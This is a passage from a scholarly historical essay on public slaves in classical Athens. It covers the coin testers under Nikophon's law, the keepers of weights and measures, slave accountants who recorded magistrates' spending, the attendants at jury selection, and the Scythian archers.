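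*Athenian Currency in the Late Fifth and Early Fourth Century B.C.* (Giovannini 1975) traces the trouble further back. The mint had almost stopped producing silver coins by the end of the Peloponnesian War, and it took years to recover. Merchants made do with owls from abroad, and with several varieties in circulation, forgers found it easier to pass bad coins. The two accounts are compatible, but Giovannini's better explains why people could no longer tell good coins from bad by sight.

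Most of the foreign owls were good silver. Egypt had almost no coinage of its own in the early fourth century, but its pharaohs hired Greek soldiers to fight Persia, who probably asked for money they knew. Some owls in Egyptian hoards look exactly like Athenian ones, while others are obvious imitations. A die for striking owls turned up at Tel el-Athrib in Egypt, but several numismatists have questioned whether such dies are genuine. Syria, Arabia and Palestine may have produced owls too.

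### The tester's instructions

The tester in the city sat "among the tables" of the bankers and money-changers in the Agora every day except when people made payments to the city. On those days he went to the Council chamber, where the Receivers took in the money, so he could stop a man from paying for a confiscated farm in plated coins. Anyone in the Agora with a doubtful coin apparently had to wait until he returned.

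The tester approved a coin if it was silver and had the official stamp, and sellers then had to accept it. The stamp alone was not enough, because a dishonest mint worker could have used the official dies on bad metal.

If a coin had a bronze or lead core, or was otherwise debased, the tester had to cut through it at once. The coin became the sacred property of the Mother of the Gods, and he deposited it with the Council. The law offered the owner no compensation.

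If a coin was foreign silver with the same design as an Athenian owl, the tester gave it back. The stone is damaged at this point, and Stroud restores the missing words as "if it is good". The translation in Attic Inscriptions Online tentatively has the tester "test cut" the coin before returning it. Either way, the clause covers only imitations of owls. The law gave the tester no instructions about coins with quite different designs, such as those of Corinth.

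Finds from the Agora match the clause about counterfeits. By the time Stroud wrote, excavators had recovered twenty-two plated owls there, and three of them had a deep gash across the face that exposed the core. Two of the three came from the area of the Metroon and the Council house, and Stroud concludes that officials had confiscated these two, cut them and placed them in the shrine. This is convincing, but the other nineteen had no gash, so either their owners never showed them to a tester or a tester approved them.

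### How a tester could detect a plated coin

Forgers made plated coins by covering a core of cheaper metal with a thin layer of silver. The law contains no method for detecting them, so historians have to work from the coins and later descriptions.

Weighing would have caught some counterfeits. Bronze is about a sixth lighter than silver, so a bronze-cored owl of normal size weighs too little. A four-drachma owl should weigh about 17.2 grams. The two gashed coins from near the Metroon weigh 12.55 and 13.56 grams, and a man who handled owls all day might have felt the difference. But another plated owl, now in the national coin collection in Athens, weighs 16.79 grams, about as much as a worn genuine coin. Someone gashed that one too, so he must have had another way of detecting it. Corrosion may have changed these weights. Lead is slightly heavier than silver, so a lead core would not have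 made a coin too light.

Stroud thinks testers probably used a touchstone, a dark stone on which they rubbed the metal to compare the colour of its streak with that of good silver. This works well for silver mixed with copper but is less useful for plated coins unless the plating has worn thin, because only the surface touches the stone. Stroud also points to the lectures of the philosopher Epictetus, from almost five hundred years later, which describe a tester who looks at a coin, feels it, smells it and finally drops it to hear how it rings.

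None of these tests was certain. Genuine owls often had small flaws from the dies or the striking, and a forger inside the mint could have produced a perfect design. Much of a tester's skill must have come from handling thousands of coins. Private bankers also employed testers, so the skill was not unique to public slaves, but few magistrates could have learned it during a year in office.

### From the market stall to the verdict

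Suppose a man in the Agora offers a four-drachma owl for a jar of oil, and the seller thinks it is plated. The buyer takes it to the tester. If the tester finds a bronze core, he cuts the coin and keeps it for the Council, and the buyer has lost four drachmas. The law does not cover what the Council did next, but Stroud thinks the Athenians probably tried to find out where counterfeits came from. An older law, which some Athenians attributed to Solon, punished debasing the coinage with death. Someone who had received a bad coin in good faith would presumably have had to explain where he got it.

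If the tester approved the coin, the seller had to accept it. If he still refused, anyone who knew of it could denounce him. In most of the city, the denouncer went to the conveners of the People (*syllogeis*), a board of thirty who also helped to supervise attendance at the Assembly. In the grain markets he went to the grain guardians, and elsewhere in Piraeus to the managers of the import and export market.

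These officials could themselves decide cases worth up to ten drachmas. They had to bring larger cases before a jury, which the court presidents, six of the nine archons, had to provide on request. The law does not make clear how the officials valued a case. If they counted only the disputed coin, a single owl would always have fallen below the limit, so they may have counted the goods that the seller stood to lose.

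A seller who lost the case forfeited what he had on sale that day, so a citizen could lose a day's stock for disagreeing with a slave. A successful denouncer received half of the forfeited goods. These rules gave the buyer a strong reason to pursue a quarrel over a few drachmas and the seller a strong reason to give in.

### Penalties, and whether anyone could challenge the tester

Nikophon set out penalties for nearly everyone who had a part in the procedure.

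| Offender | Offence | Penalty | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester in the city | Leaving his seat, or not testing as the law required | Fifty lashes | Conveners of the People |
| Free seller | Refusing a coin that the tester had approved | Loss of the goods on sale that day | The officials for that market, or a court |
| Slave seller | The same | Fifty lashes, and probably loss of the goods | The officials for that market, after a court case if the sum was large |
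| Market official | Failing to follow the law | Removal from office and a fine of up to 500 drachmas | The Council |
| Court presidents | Failing to provide a court | A fine, perhaps of 1,000 drachmas | Not stated |

The law treated the tester and the official very differently. Any citizen in good standing could report an official to the Council, which had to convict him before punishing him. The law does not mention a hearing for the tester. Fifty lashes was the usual penalty for public slaves, and the historian Gustave Glotz argued that it was the most anyone in Athens could receive. A convicted official lost his post, but the law has no provision for replacing a tester after a flogging. A man who could recognise a plated coin was harder to replace than a member of the board, who was a citizen chosen by lot.

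The threat of the whip may help to explain why testers served honestly, but it applied to absence and breaches of procedure. The law has no penalty for an honest mistake. The requirement to test "according to the law" better fits a tester who ignored his instructions, for example by handing a counterfeit back uncut, though someone could have argued that a tester who approved a plated coin had also broken it.

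Nikophon's law had no clause allowing an appeal against the tester's verdict. But the cut the tester made in a condemned coin gave its owner one safeguard, whether or not Nikophon intended it. It exposed the inside of the coin, so the owner and everyone else at the tables could see whether the core was bronze. If it was silver, they could see that the tester had ruined a good coin. The cut would not have helped with a coin of debased silver, which looks the same all the way through.

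A seller who thought that the tester had approved a bad coin was worse off, because an approved coin stayed whole. He had to accept it or risk losing his goods. If the case went to court, the charge was refusing an approved coin, and the law did not make the coin's quality a defence. He could complain about the tester to the conveners and, if they ignored a clear breach, report them to the Council. A copy of the law stood among the tables, so he could point to the relevant clause. But these complaints concerned the tester's conduct, and his decision about the coin still stood.

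### The dispute over foreign owls

Historians disagree about whether sellers had to accept good foreign owls. Stroud thinks they did. He argues that a tester who judged such a coin good silver and handed it back had approved it, and the law punished anyone who refused "whatever" silver the tester approved. He adds that the Athenians would hardly have been so lenient towards imitations if they had blamed these coins for the crisis. They may even have wanted foreign rulers to keep striking good owls.

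Giovannini replies that handing a coin back means only that the tester did not confiscate it. The first clause defines the coins people must accept, and it requires the official stamp as well as good silver. The next clause requires the tester to test "on these terms". Stroud objected, in a letter to Giovannini, that to approve a coin could just mean to find it good. Giovannini answered that the same verb is unlikely to have one meaning at the start of the law and a wider one a few lines later. He also finds it odd that a city troubled by counterfeits would invite more imitations from every possible source.

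Giovannini's reading fits the wording of the law better than Stroud's. If sellers had to accept both kinds of good owl, Nikophon had little reason to mention the official stamp. But Giovannini's reading makes the tester's job much harder. Besides judging the metal, which is all Stroud's view requires, he had to tell an Athenian owl from a good Egyptian one, which modern specialists cannot always do. The best imitations must often have passed as Athenian whatever the law intended, and detecting the less perfect ones would have depended heavily on the slave's eye.

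The restoration in Attic Inscriptions Online does not settle whether sellers had to accept good foreign owls. If the tester made a small cut in every foreign owl, he could see that it was silver inside, whether or not the seller then had to take it. The numismatist T. V. Buttrey published another study of the law in 1979, and *Athenian Mercantilism* still describes the reconstruction of the text as much debated. *Athenian Mercantilism* goes further than Giovannini and argues that the law aimed to eliminate foreign coinage. That aim is hard to reconcile with an instruction to return good foreign owls to their owners.

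### The tester at Piraeus

Nikophon's law created a second post at Piraeus, for shipowners, merchants and "all the others". The Council was to appoint one of the existing public slaves or, if it could not find a suitable man, buy one with money from the Receivers. Ismard cites this clause as evidence that cities bought slaves for particular tasks. Stroud thinks the Council could have bought a trained man from a banker or a silversmith. If so, the city could acquire an expert who had already learned his skill in private business.

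The new tester was to sit beside a stone slab of Poseidon, where a second copy of the law would stand. The managers of the market had to make sure he was there, and Stroud presumes they also flogged him if he was not.

His pay began on the day of his appointment. For the rest of that year the Receivers were to give him as much as the tester in the city, and after that his pay would come from the same source as the mint workers' pay. According to Stroud, the source changed because the city had already set aside that year's money for the mint, which covered only the existing staff. The Athenians evidently did not want to wait for the next budget. The law does not state the amount, because the Receivers already knew what they paid the tester in the city.

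### Lakon and the earlier testers

The arrangements for pay show that there was a tester in the city before 375/4. Nikophon also refers to him as already having a place among the tables. It is uncertain how much earlier the post began.

Stroud proposes a date of 398/7 or earlier, based on a record of a man named Lakon. An inventory from that year of the Hekatompedon, a temple treasury on the Acropolis, lists a sealed box of counterfeit staters, a type of large coin, marked as "from Lakon". The same entry appears in the lists for at least seven later years. Lakon is recorded without a father's name or a deme, the local district to which a citizen belonged, and an Athenian slave of the period had the same name. Stroud suggests that Lakon was a public slave who had confiscated the coins while doing his job.

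This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. Free men in Athens were also called Lakon, and the note could just as well mean that officials had confiscated the coins from him. A. M. Woodward thought Lakon might have been a resident foreigner. Dina Peppas-Delmousou took him for the chairman of the presiding councillors and thought he had withdrawn the coins from use. If he was a tester, the post may be older, because Woodward recognised the same entry in a fragment of a late fifth-century inventory.

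Testers are also rare in the record after 375/4. The late fourth-century inscription in which the slave Skylax fetches accounts (IG II² 1492) also mentions a man testing gold. Its editor, Ulrich Köhler, guessed that this man was a public slave, and Nikophon's law makes his guess more likely to be right. In *L'esclave-expert et le citoyen* (2015), a review of Ismard's book, Demont points out that the sources reveal only a few expert slaves, and he names the coin testers first. The evidence for the testers is strong because a law sets out what they did. It would be risky to assume that many other public slaves had as much authority.

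### The keepers of the weights and measures

Athens also used public slaves to keep its standard weights and measures, but the evidence dates from about 250 years after Nikophon's law. For the fourth century, Aristotle mentions only citizen officials, five for the city and five for Piraeus, who made sure that sellers used honest measures. The slaves appear in a decree from about 120 BCE (IG II² 1013), when Rome already dominated Greece.

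Most of its text survives because a French priest, Michel Fourmont, copied it in 1729 at a house in Athens. The stone has since disappeared, but excavators found a small piece of another copy in the Agora in 1934. In *Ex schedis Fourmonti*, Doyen (2016) used Fourmont's pencil draft. Earlier editors had relied on a neat copy that Fourmont's nephew made at least ten years later, which introduced new mistakes.

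The decree regulated trade in detail. Sellers of walnuts, dates or olives, for example, had to use a heaped measure five fingers deep with a rim one finger wide. Excavators in the Agora have found a measure that fits this description exactly. The decree also raised the commercial mina, the unit of weight for most goods, from the weight of 138 silver drachmas (about 600 grams) to that of 150 (about 650 grams). Every shop and workshop had to use the new standards, so officials and traders needed reliable copies.

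According to Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about weights and measures*, a citizen named Diodoros handed the master measures to three public slaves. One worked in the Skias, the round building in the Agora where the presiding councillors ate, one in Piraeus and one at Eleusis. They had to keep the originals safe and give copies to officials and anyone else who needed them. They could not alter the originals or take anything out of the buildings except the lead copies. Doyen explains that lead was cheap and soft, so the slaves could make and mark these copies on the spot. Craftsmen probably made the bronze, clay and wooden ones elsewhere, and officials checked them afterwards.

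The Piraeus slave may have been connected with the coin testers. According to the decree, he worked "with" someone, but the next word is damaged. Editors usually restore it as the manager of the harbour. Doyen suggests that, if they are right, the slave could have been the tester himself, but finds it equally possible that the missing word is "tester".

A slave who changed a measure could have cheated a whole market, and the decree contains several precautions. It required copies of the main weights and measures to be sent to the Acropolis. This put standards in four places, so an altered one would not have matched the others. The decree also barred officials from changing the standards, and an official who made a larger or smaller measure owed a thousand drachmas. The same law applied to any official, private individual or public slave who tampered with the standards, and the Council of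 the Areopagus, made up of former archons, had to punish him.

The slaves also faced a flogging for misconduct in their work. The clause is badly damaged, but one offence seems to have been charging people money. The presiding councillors and the general in charge of the infantry punished slaves in the Skias, and the chief priest and the supervisors of the festival punished those at Eleusis. These officials were to match the punishment to the seriousness of the offence, whereas Nikophon had fixed the tester's penalty at fifty lashes.

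The three men held their posts for a limited time, though the decree does not say how long. When new slaves took over, the outgoing ones had to give them all the master measures with a list, and deposit in the Metroon a handwritten account of what they had received and passed on. They recorded the handover to their successors much as magistrates did, so by this date the city did not rely on one man's memory.

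### A disputed phrase

The decree sets a penalty for a slave who failed to deposit this account, but historians disagree about what the penalty was. The Greek word for the work is *leitourgia* (public service), which the Athenians also used for duties that rich citizens performed at their own expense. Only the end of the adjective before *leitourgia* survives in Fourmont's copy.

August Boeckh, the first editor, restored the word as "another", so that the text barred the slave from holding another public service. After the Agora fragment was discovered, Benjamin Meritt preferred "free", because he saw what looked like the first two letters of that word. Ismard adopted Meritt's version. Demont reports that Ismard cites the phrase as *eleutheria leitourgia* and takes it to mean a service that secured the citizens' freedom. Ismard sees a paradox in it, since this political freedom rested on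 the work of slaves.

Demont points out that the phrase needs the adjective *eleuthera* ("free"), not the noun *eleutheria* ("freedom"), which gives "free service". He also warns that the phrase is a restoration, is late, and occurs nowhere else. Doyen rejects it altogether. He thinks the two letters on the Agora fragment belong to the verb "to hold", and he returns to Boeckh's "another". The translation in Attic Inscriptions Online also has "another".

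Doyen's version is much more likely because it gives the clause a plain meaning, while Meritt never explained what a "free service" would be. Ismard's paradox may still be a fair description of Athens, but this decree is not good evidence for it. Doyen's reading also implies that the slaves wanted to hold other posts, since a ban on doing so would not otherwise have been a punishment.

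## Slaves who kept officials' accounts and ran jury selection

The keepers of the weights and measures wrote accounts of what they themselves had received and passed on. Other public slaves recorded what citizen magistrates did with the city's property. Ismard calls these men genuine accountants who helped the magistrates and supervised them. Inscriptions show several of them at work, but the evidence that they supervised anyone is thinner and comes mostly from speeches by Demosthenes.

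### The bronze store on the Acropolis

In 353/2 BCE the Athenians ordered a public slave named Eukles to inventory everything in the Chalkotheke, a storehouse for bronze objects on the Acropolis.

Each new board of magistrates needed a list of what it was taking over. Without one, the old board could blame it for earlier losses, and it might have to answer for them. Secretaries made copies of Eukles' list, which would have exposed any later change to it. The copies would not have revealed anything he had left out, unless the secretaries were there while he counted.

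The name Eukles appears again in an inscription three years later, and then at Eleusis, where a public slave called Eukles kept the building accounts in either 336/5 or 333/2. If these entries all refer to one man, he worked for the city for at least seventeen years. But two slaves could easily have had the same name, and none of the entries gives an age or origin.

Two other slaves, Leon and Zopyrion, copied an inventory of sacred objects for the treasurers of Athena at the end of the fourth century. They appear in the same inscription as Skylax, who fetched accounts from the archive.

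### The building site at Eleusis

In 329/8 BCE a public slave named Telophilos kept the accounts of the building work at Eleusis, as Eukles had a few years earlier. Telophilos recorded what the magistrates in charge spent. Public slaves also weighed the tools in front of the architect, presumably so that nobody could steal the metal.

The Athenians chose both Eukles and Telophilos for this work by a show of hands. They chose most magistrates by lot, so they took more care to find a skilled man to keep the accounts than to find skilled men for many of the offices whose spending he might record.

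The accounts from Eleusis are also the basis for Ismard's view that public slaves earned about as much as magistrates. He cites two entries, including the one about Eukles. The comparison is uncertain because historians disagree about how many magistrates were paid in the fourth century. Aristotle mentions payments to only a few of the officials he describes, such as the nine archons, the archon for the island of Salamis, who got a drachma a day, and the magistrates whom Athens sent to Samos, Skyros, Lemnos and Imbros.

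The historian David Pritchard argues that the city did pay its magistrates, partly because the Athenians would not have let them live off improper gains. Hansen's *Misthos for Magistrates?* (2013) replies to Pritchard, citing as its main evidence a speech in which the orator Hypereides told jurors that they willingly let generals profit a good deal. If Hansen is right, some slave accountants may have been better paid than the citizens whose spending they recorded.

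### Equipment in the dockyards

Opsigonos worked in the naval arsenals under two successive magistrates between 323 and 321 BCE. On the Council's orders, he kept the list of public equipment that the city bought or sold. No evidence survives of how he got the post.

Another speech in the Demosthenic collection mentions public slaves in the dockyards. It concerns a quarrel over ship's equipment, the kind of dispute a reliable list could settle. The city owned the equipment but lent it to rich citizens who each ran a warship for a year, so it changed hands constantly. A slave who had been there the year before could tell a new magistrate what the previous magistrate had bought, and the new one could check this against the list.

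### Generals on campaign

Generals were harder to monitor because they raised and spent money far from Athens. In 341 BCE Demosthenes defended the general Diopeithes, who was operating near the Hellespont without funds from the city. In *On the Chersonese* (translated 1912) he says that every Athenian commander took money from places such as Chios and Erythrae. The payments were called "benevolences" and bought protection for merchant ships. A commander with one or two ships got less than one with a larger force.

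Demosthenes wanted Athens to maintain a permanent force and fund it properly. He told the Assembly to provide paymasters and "a staff of servants", to watch the funds as strictly as possible, and to hold these men responsible for the money and the general for the fighting. The Greek word translated as "servants" is *dēmosioi*. Ismard takes the passage as evidence that public slaves went on campaign and recorded the exact expenses under the orders of treasurers. He cites an ancient commentator's note on another speech by Demosthenes, the *Second Olynthiac*, as confirmation.

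This is probably true of some expeditions, since Demosthenes mentions the slaves without explaining what they were for. But he was making a proposal, and his description of the "benevolences" suggests that the Athenians often had little idea what their generals collected. Even a careful slave could record only the money that passed through the treasurer's hands. The commentator is weaker evidence than he might seem, because he could have been relying on passages like this one.

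Oscar Jacob thought that Autonomos, a man mentioned in another speech, was one of these campaign accountants. Autonomos worked alongside Antimachos, the steward of the general Timotheos, but did not suffer the same penalty when Antimachos was punished. Jacob inferred that Autonomos was a public slave, and Ismard finds the idea attractive because a neutral record-keeper would not have shared the blame. But a free clerk could also have escaped the penalty if the jurors thought him innocent, and Autonomos, which means "independent", would be an odd name for a slave.

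### Androtion and the gold crowns

The clearest evidence that Athenians valued a public slave's presence is an accusation that one was absent. It comes from *Against Androtion* (translated 1935), a speech Demosthenes wrote in the 350s BCE for a man prosecuting the politician Androtion. Among other things, the speaker attacks Androtion over gold crowns that allied cities had dedicated to Athens.

Androtion had told the people that the crowns' leaves were rotten with age and falling off. The speaker replies that the leaves were gold, not violets or roses. The Athenians nevertheless let Androtion melt the crowns down, which also destroyed the inscriptions recording which cities gave them and why.

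When Androtion had earlier arranged to collect taxes, he included a clause requiring the "public accountant" (again *dēmosios* in the Greek) to attend. He included no such clause for the crowns, which according to the speaker made him "orator, goldsmith, business manager, and auditor of accounts" all at once. The speaker argues that Androtion, by accepting the slave's presence at the tax collection, had admitted that the city should trust its own servants and not him, and that the later omission therefore proves he meant to steal.

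The speaker also points out that Androtion had provided the safeguard where it mattered less. Every taxpayer was bound to check what he had paid, but nobody outside the workshop knew how much gold had gone into the furnace or come out. A slave's record might have been the only check there.

This is a hostile speech, and a missing clause does not prove a theft. Demosthenes reused the passage in *Against Timocrates*, where the speaker adds that Androtion chose his friend Timocrates to help with the melting. So Androtion had not worked entirely alone, although a friend was hardly an independent witness. The argument does establish that a jury could be expected to see a public slave's attendance as a normal precaution, and to be suspicious when a politician did without it.

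The Athenians took this precaution in a similar case more than two centuries later, at the end of the second century BCE. The Council chose a public slave named Sopatros by a show of hands to work with a commission that was melting down offerings on the Acropolis.

### The record at a magistrate's final examination

According to Aristotle, ten auditors drawn by lot from the Council checked magistrates' accounts in every prytany. At the final examination at the end of the year, a separate board could charge a magistrate with "unfair dealing" as well as with embezzlement or bribery. The penalty for unfair dealing was the sum itself, rather than ten times as much, and it doubled if he had not paid by the ninth prytany.

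Ismard says that public slaves certified the financial documents used to settle disputes at this examination. No surviving source describes such a hearing, so the details are guesswork. Suppose a magistrate claimed to have spent 300 drachmas on timber, but the slave's account showed only 200. The auditors could have accused him of embezzling the difference, and if the jurors convicted him, he would have owed the city ten times that amount, 1,000 drachmas. Without the slave's account, they would have had to rely on the magistrate's own figures and on anyone who came forward to dispute them.

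Ismard also points out that inscriptions often name the slave who did the accounting. He thinks the name worked like a signature and gave the document its legal value. Auditors would at least have known from it whom to ask about a doubtful entry.

No magistrate is known to have challenged a public slave's figures. A magistrate could presumably have told the jurors that the slave was careless or had taken a bribe, much as Mantitheos told the Council that anyone could have had his own name wiped off the cavalry list. No known law made a slave's record binding on a jury, whereas a seller had to accept the coin tester's approval.

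The slave himself did not undergo an audit, though almost everyone else who served the city did. In a speech reprinted in *Aeschines speeches* (2019), Aeschines lists priestly families, members of the Areopagus, and citizens who ran warships among those audited even if they had handled no public money. These people could answer for their offences with their property. According to *Against Timocrates*, the biggest difference between a slave and a free man is that a slave's body answers for all his misdeeds, while a free man is physically punished only as a last resort.

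A slave accountant was not fully independent of the magistrates whose accounts he kept. He worked beside them all year and often took their orders, so he had good reason to stay on friendly terms. But he could expect new superiors the following year, and if they found something missing, he would have to explain his own list to them. This made it risky to cover up a theft for a man about to leave office.

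### Choosing a jury

Public slaves also worked in the courts, where the Athenians gave them much less discretion. Aristotle devotes the last seven chapters of his treatise to how the courts chose jurors and counted their votes.

Each juror had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and one of the first ten letters of the alphabet. The letters divided the jurors of each tribe into ten roughly equal sections. Every tribe had its own entrance to the courts, with ten chests for the tickets and two allotment machines (*klērotēria*). These machines were upright slabs with columns to hold the tickets, though the English translation calls them "rooms". The surviving stone examples are later than the treatise. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, proposes a date in the 160s BCE for them.

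When the jurors had dropped their tickets into the chests, an archon drew one ticket from each chest. The man whose ticket was drawn put the rest of his section's tickets into one column of one of two machines. Each machine had five columns, enough for all ten sections between them. The archon then drew black and white dice. Each white die selected five men, one from each column, and each black die sent five home. A tribe that had to supply a hundred jurors therefore needed twenty white dice, ten for each machine.

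Each man selected drew a counter marked with the letter of a court and showed it to the archon, who threw the man's ticket into the chest for that court. The juror received a staff in the colour painted over the court's entrance and took his seat. Neither the juror nor a litigant could choose which court the juror sat in.

Another draw assigned the magistrates to the courts, so none knew beforehand where he would preside. In each court the magistrate then picked five jurors by lot. One looked after the water-clock that timed the speeches, and four dealt with the votes.

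After the speeches, these four gave every juror two bronze ballots. The one with a pierced stem counted for the prosecutor and the one with a solid stem for the defendant. The juror covered the ends of the stems with his fingers, dropped the ballot he wanted to count into a bronze urn, and put the other into a wooden one. He also got a token that he later exchanged for his pay. *Aristotle's Athenaion Politeia 65,2* describes a different token, which he had received on entering the court.

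### The attendants' part

Attendants helped at five points in this procedure.

| Stage | What the attendants did | Who made the draw, check or count |
|---|---|---|
| Giving each court a letter | Put up the letter at the court | A court president |
| Choosing the men who filled the machines | Shook the chests of tickets | A court president |
| Sending jurors to their courts | Looked at each juror's counter and gave him a staff | An archon had already checked the counter |
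| Preparing to return tickets and pay jurors | Carried the chests of tickets to the courts | Jurors chosen by lot |
| Counting the votes | Emptied the bronze urn on to a board with a hole for each ballot | Four jurors chosen by lot |

In the *Ἀθηναίων Πολιτεία*, Aristotle calls these attendants public only once, when they carry the chests. Elsewhere he uses just *hypēretēs* (attendant), which could describe a slave or a free man. Historians infer that all of them were public slaves, which is reasonable because the tasks follow one another in a single procedure and none required a citizen. But the Greek phrase for the men with the chests is literally "the attendants, the public ones", and Aristotle may have added "the public ones" to distinguish them from attendants who were not public slaves.

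Ismard claims more than Aristotle's text supports. He says that public slaves organised the draw for jurors, helped assign magistrates to courts, and counted the ballots. Aristotle does not mention an attendant when the magistrates draw their courts, and he says that jurors chosen by lot counted the votes. Ismard also cites Plutarch's life of Demosthenes, in which public slaves open the courts, but this is evidence only that they were present, not that they controlled the result.

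A dishonest attendant would have had trouble changing a jury. He could have let a friend into the wrong court by giving him a staff of the wrong colour, but the friend's ticket would still have gone to the court he had drawn, where officials used the tickets to call jurors up for their pay. One court would have had an extra juror and the other would have been one short. When the attendants emptied the urn after the vote, the ballots lay in rows on a board where both litigants could see them.

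Aristotle explains that the Athenians drew lots to choose who filled the jury-selection machines, because someone who always did the job might cheat. They had no such rule for the slave accountants, who were useful partly because they did the same job for years. Filling the machines was simple enough for any juror to learn in a morning, so the city lost nothing by changing the men who did it.

### Long service and "hidden power"

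Hermogenes counted votes at Akmonia under the Roman Empire for seventeen years, the longest any public slave is known to have stayed in one post. After the count, the public slaves there gave the result to officials called *dogmatographoi*, who made the permanent record of the decree. In Athens, public slaves seem to have had no part in the Assembly's votes.

Other known periods of service are shorter. On Delos, an island Athens then controlled, a slave named Peritas kept an inventory of the property of Artemis and Asclepius for several years in the second century BCE. Later that century, Eutychides served at a sanctuary there for three years running. For classical Athens itself, the best evidence is still Opsigonos with his two magistrates, unless all the entries for Eukles refer to one man.

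In 1928 the historian Gustave Glotz wrote that such slaves held a "hidden power" over the magistrates, who were only their "apparent masters". A magistrate new to the dockyards, for example, needed Opsigonos to tell him what the city owned, and would have struggled to tell whether the answer was complete. But Glotz's claim is about what slaves could do, and no Athenian source describes one who misled a magistrate or got his own way against him.

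The Athenians also decided whether a slave would keep a record at all. Androtion left the public accountant out of the decree when he melted down the crowns, so he did not have to bribe or overrule the man.

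## The Scythian archers, the jailers and the executioner

Some public slaves were employed to use force against citizens. In the fifth century BCE, slave archers removed people from the Assembly, made arrests and guarded prisoners. The Athenians called them Scythians, after the nomads who lived north of the Black Sea. Other slaves guarded the prison and executed condemned men. No surviving law sets out the duties of these men as Nikophon's law does for the coin testers. Much of the evidence for the archers comes from comedy.

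### The purchase of the archers

Two speeches record, in almost the same words, that Athens bought the archers. Aeschines, in *On the Embassy*, his defence speech of 343 BCE, lists what the city gained from an earlier peace with Sparta, including a new wall, a hundred warships, three hundred cavalrymen and three hundred Scythians. Andocides gives nearly the same list in *On the Peace*, supposedly delivered in about 391.

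The two passages are not independent, because one writer must have copied the other. Scholars used to assume that Aeschines was the copyist. In *Major Events in the Recent Past in Assembly Speeches* (2021), Edward Harris argues that someone wrote *On the Peace* much later and took the list from Aeschines. He reasons that a speaker in the Assembly could not misstate events his listeners remembered. Yet this speaker credits the Spartans with giving back the ships and walls that Athens lost in 404, although the Athenians had been rebuilding their walls since about 395 and had sent ships to a major sea battle in 394. The historian P. J. Rhodes defends the speech and takes the remark about the ships figuratively. Harris's argument is stronger, because the speaker also describes walls and ships as things Athens has yet to acquire.

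If Harris is right, the oldest evidence for the purchase is a remark made about a century later. *On the Peace* also gets names and dates wrong. It calls the Athenian negotiator Miltiades, son of Cimon, when he was Cimon, son of Miltiades, and it dates the northern Long Wall to a peace that began more than ten years after the wall was built. Ismard puts the creation of the corps somewhere between 479 and 449. Demir, in *A Newly Proposed Dating for the Recruitment by Athens of Scythian Archers*, argues from the city's internal politics that the need for the archers arose just after 457. The evidence is too poor for such an exact date, and "around the middle of the century" is probably the best we can do.

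Scythians appear in Athenian art long before the city bought its first Scythian archers. Harland's *Scythians* collects vases from about 550 onwards that show archers in Scythian caps and short tunics. TheCollector's *The Scythian Archers of Ancient Athens* treats the earliest Scythians in the city as auxiliaries who supported its heavy infantry. But David Pritchard's *The Archers of Classical Athens* (2018) points out that Athens had no archers at the battle of Marathon in 490. The vases are better evidence that Athenians already had a fixed idea of what a Scythian looked like than that Scythians served in their army.

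### Three hundred or a thousand

The higher figure for the size of the corps comes from late sources, mainly an ancient commentator on Aristophanes and the Suda, a tenth-century CE Byzantine encyclopedia. According to the translation in Suda On Line, there were a thousand archers, who first lived in tents in the middle of the Agora and later moved to the Areopagus, a nearby hill. People also called them Speusinians, after Speusinos, an otherwise unknown politician who had organised them.

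Pritchard thinks the late writers confused these slaves with the free archers who fought for Athens. The city probably created that force in 483/2, when it was expanding its fleet, and by 431 the force had 1,600 archers. Its members were poor citizens and resident foreigners, and four usually served on each warship. Athens also hired archers for particular campaigns, such as eighty Cretans for the expedition to Sicily in 415.

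Greek writers used the word *toxotai* (archers) for soldiers as well as for the public slaves, so a passage that mentions archers may not be about slaves. When an oligarchy fell in 411, for example, one of its generals escaped by tricking some of "the most barbarian" archers into escorting him to the border. Pritchard identifies these archers as foreign members of the military force, although the description would also fit the Scythian slaves.

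Pritchard's explanation of the higher figure is convincing. The duties we know about did not need a thousand men, and the military archers numbered more than a thousand. Ismard still considers the higher figure possible. If there were only 300 archers, they made up 15 to 30 percent of all public slaves by his estimate.

The archers may not all have been Scythians. Ismard suggests that some could have been Thracians or Getae, peoples who lived south and west of Scythia. The city must have bought replacements for half a century or more, and it could buy only the people traders brought to market. Athenians would presumably have kept calling them Scythians because that was the name of the job.

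The archers certainly carried whips and very likely bows. Ismard adds that they may also have had a small dagger. In one of Aristophanes' comedies, an archer threatens to cut off a man's head. No surviving source describes an archer shooting a citizen, and a bow would have been of little use in a crowded meeting. The bow may have served mainly to identify them.

### On a magistrate's order

Archers appear in several of Aristophanes' plays. In *Acharnians* (425 BCE), a man named Amphitheus interrupts the Assembly, and the herald calls for the archers. In *Knights* (424), a sausage-seller describes how the presiding councillors and the archers started to drag his rival out of the Council. In *Lysistrata* (411), women occupy the Acropolis to end the war with Sparta, and a member of an emergency board of elderly commissioners orders his archers to arrest them. In *Thesmophoriazusae*, from the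 same year, women catch a relative of the tragedian Euripides spying on their festival. A presiding councillor has an archer tie the man to a plank, guard him and whip anyone who comes near.

Plato's *Protagoras* provides evidence from outside comedy. Socrates says that when the Assembly discusses shipbuilding, it listens to shipbuilders. If anyone else tries to advise it, however rich or well born, people laugh and shout until he gives up or the archers drag him away on the orders of the presiding councillors. Plato was making a point about expertise, but it depended on readers recognising the scene.

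A decree, probably from the 440s, may also mention the slave archers. It ordered a guardhouse at the entrance to the Acropolis, with three archers to keep out robbers and runaway slaves. The text connects these archers with the tribe then presiding over the Council. Some historians infer that they were citizens, because only citizens belonged to tribes. Pritchard argues that "the tribe" here means the presiding councillors, who commanded the slave archers. On his reading, the city used slaves to keep other slaves out of its sanctuaries. This reading is plausible because the military archers had no tribal units.

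| Duty | Who gave the order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving citizens from the Agora to the Assembly | Presiding councillors | *Acharnians*, as Pritchard interprets it |
| Removing people from the Assembly | Herald or presiding councillors | *Acharnians*, Plato's *Protagoras* |
| Removing a man from the Council | Presiding councillors | *Knights* |
| Arresting people who defied an official | A commissioner | *Lysistrata* |
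| Tying up and guarding a prisoner, and whipping anyone who came near | A presiding councillor | *Thesmophoriazusae* |
| Guarding the entrance to the Acropolis | The Assembly, by decree | Inscription, if the archers were slaves |

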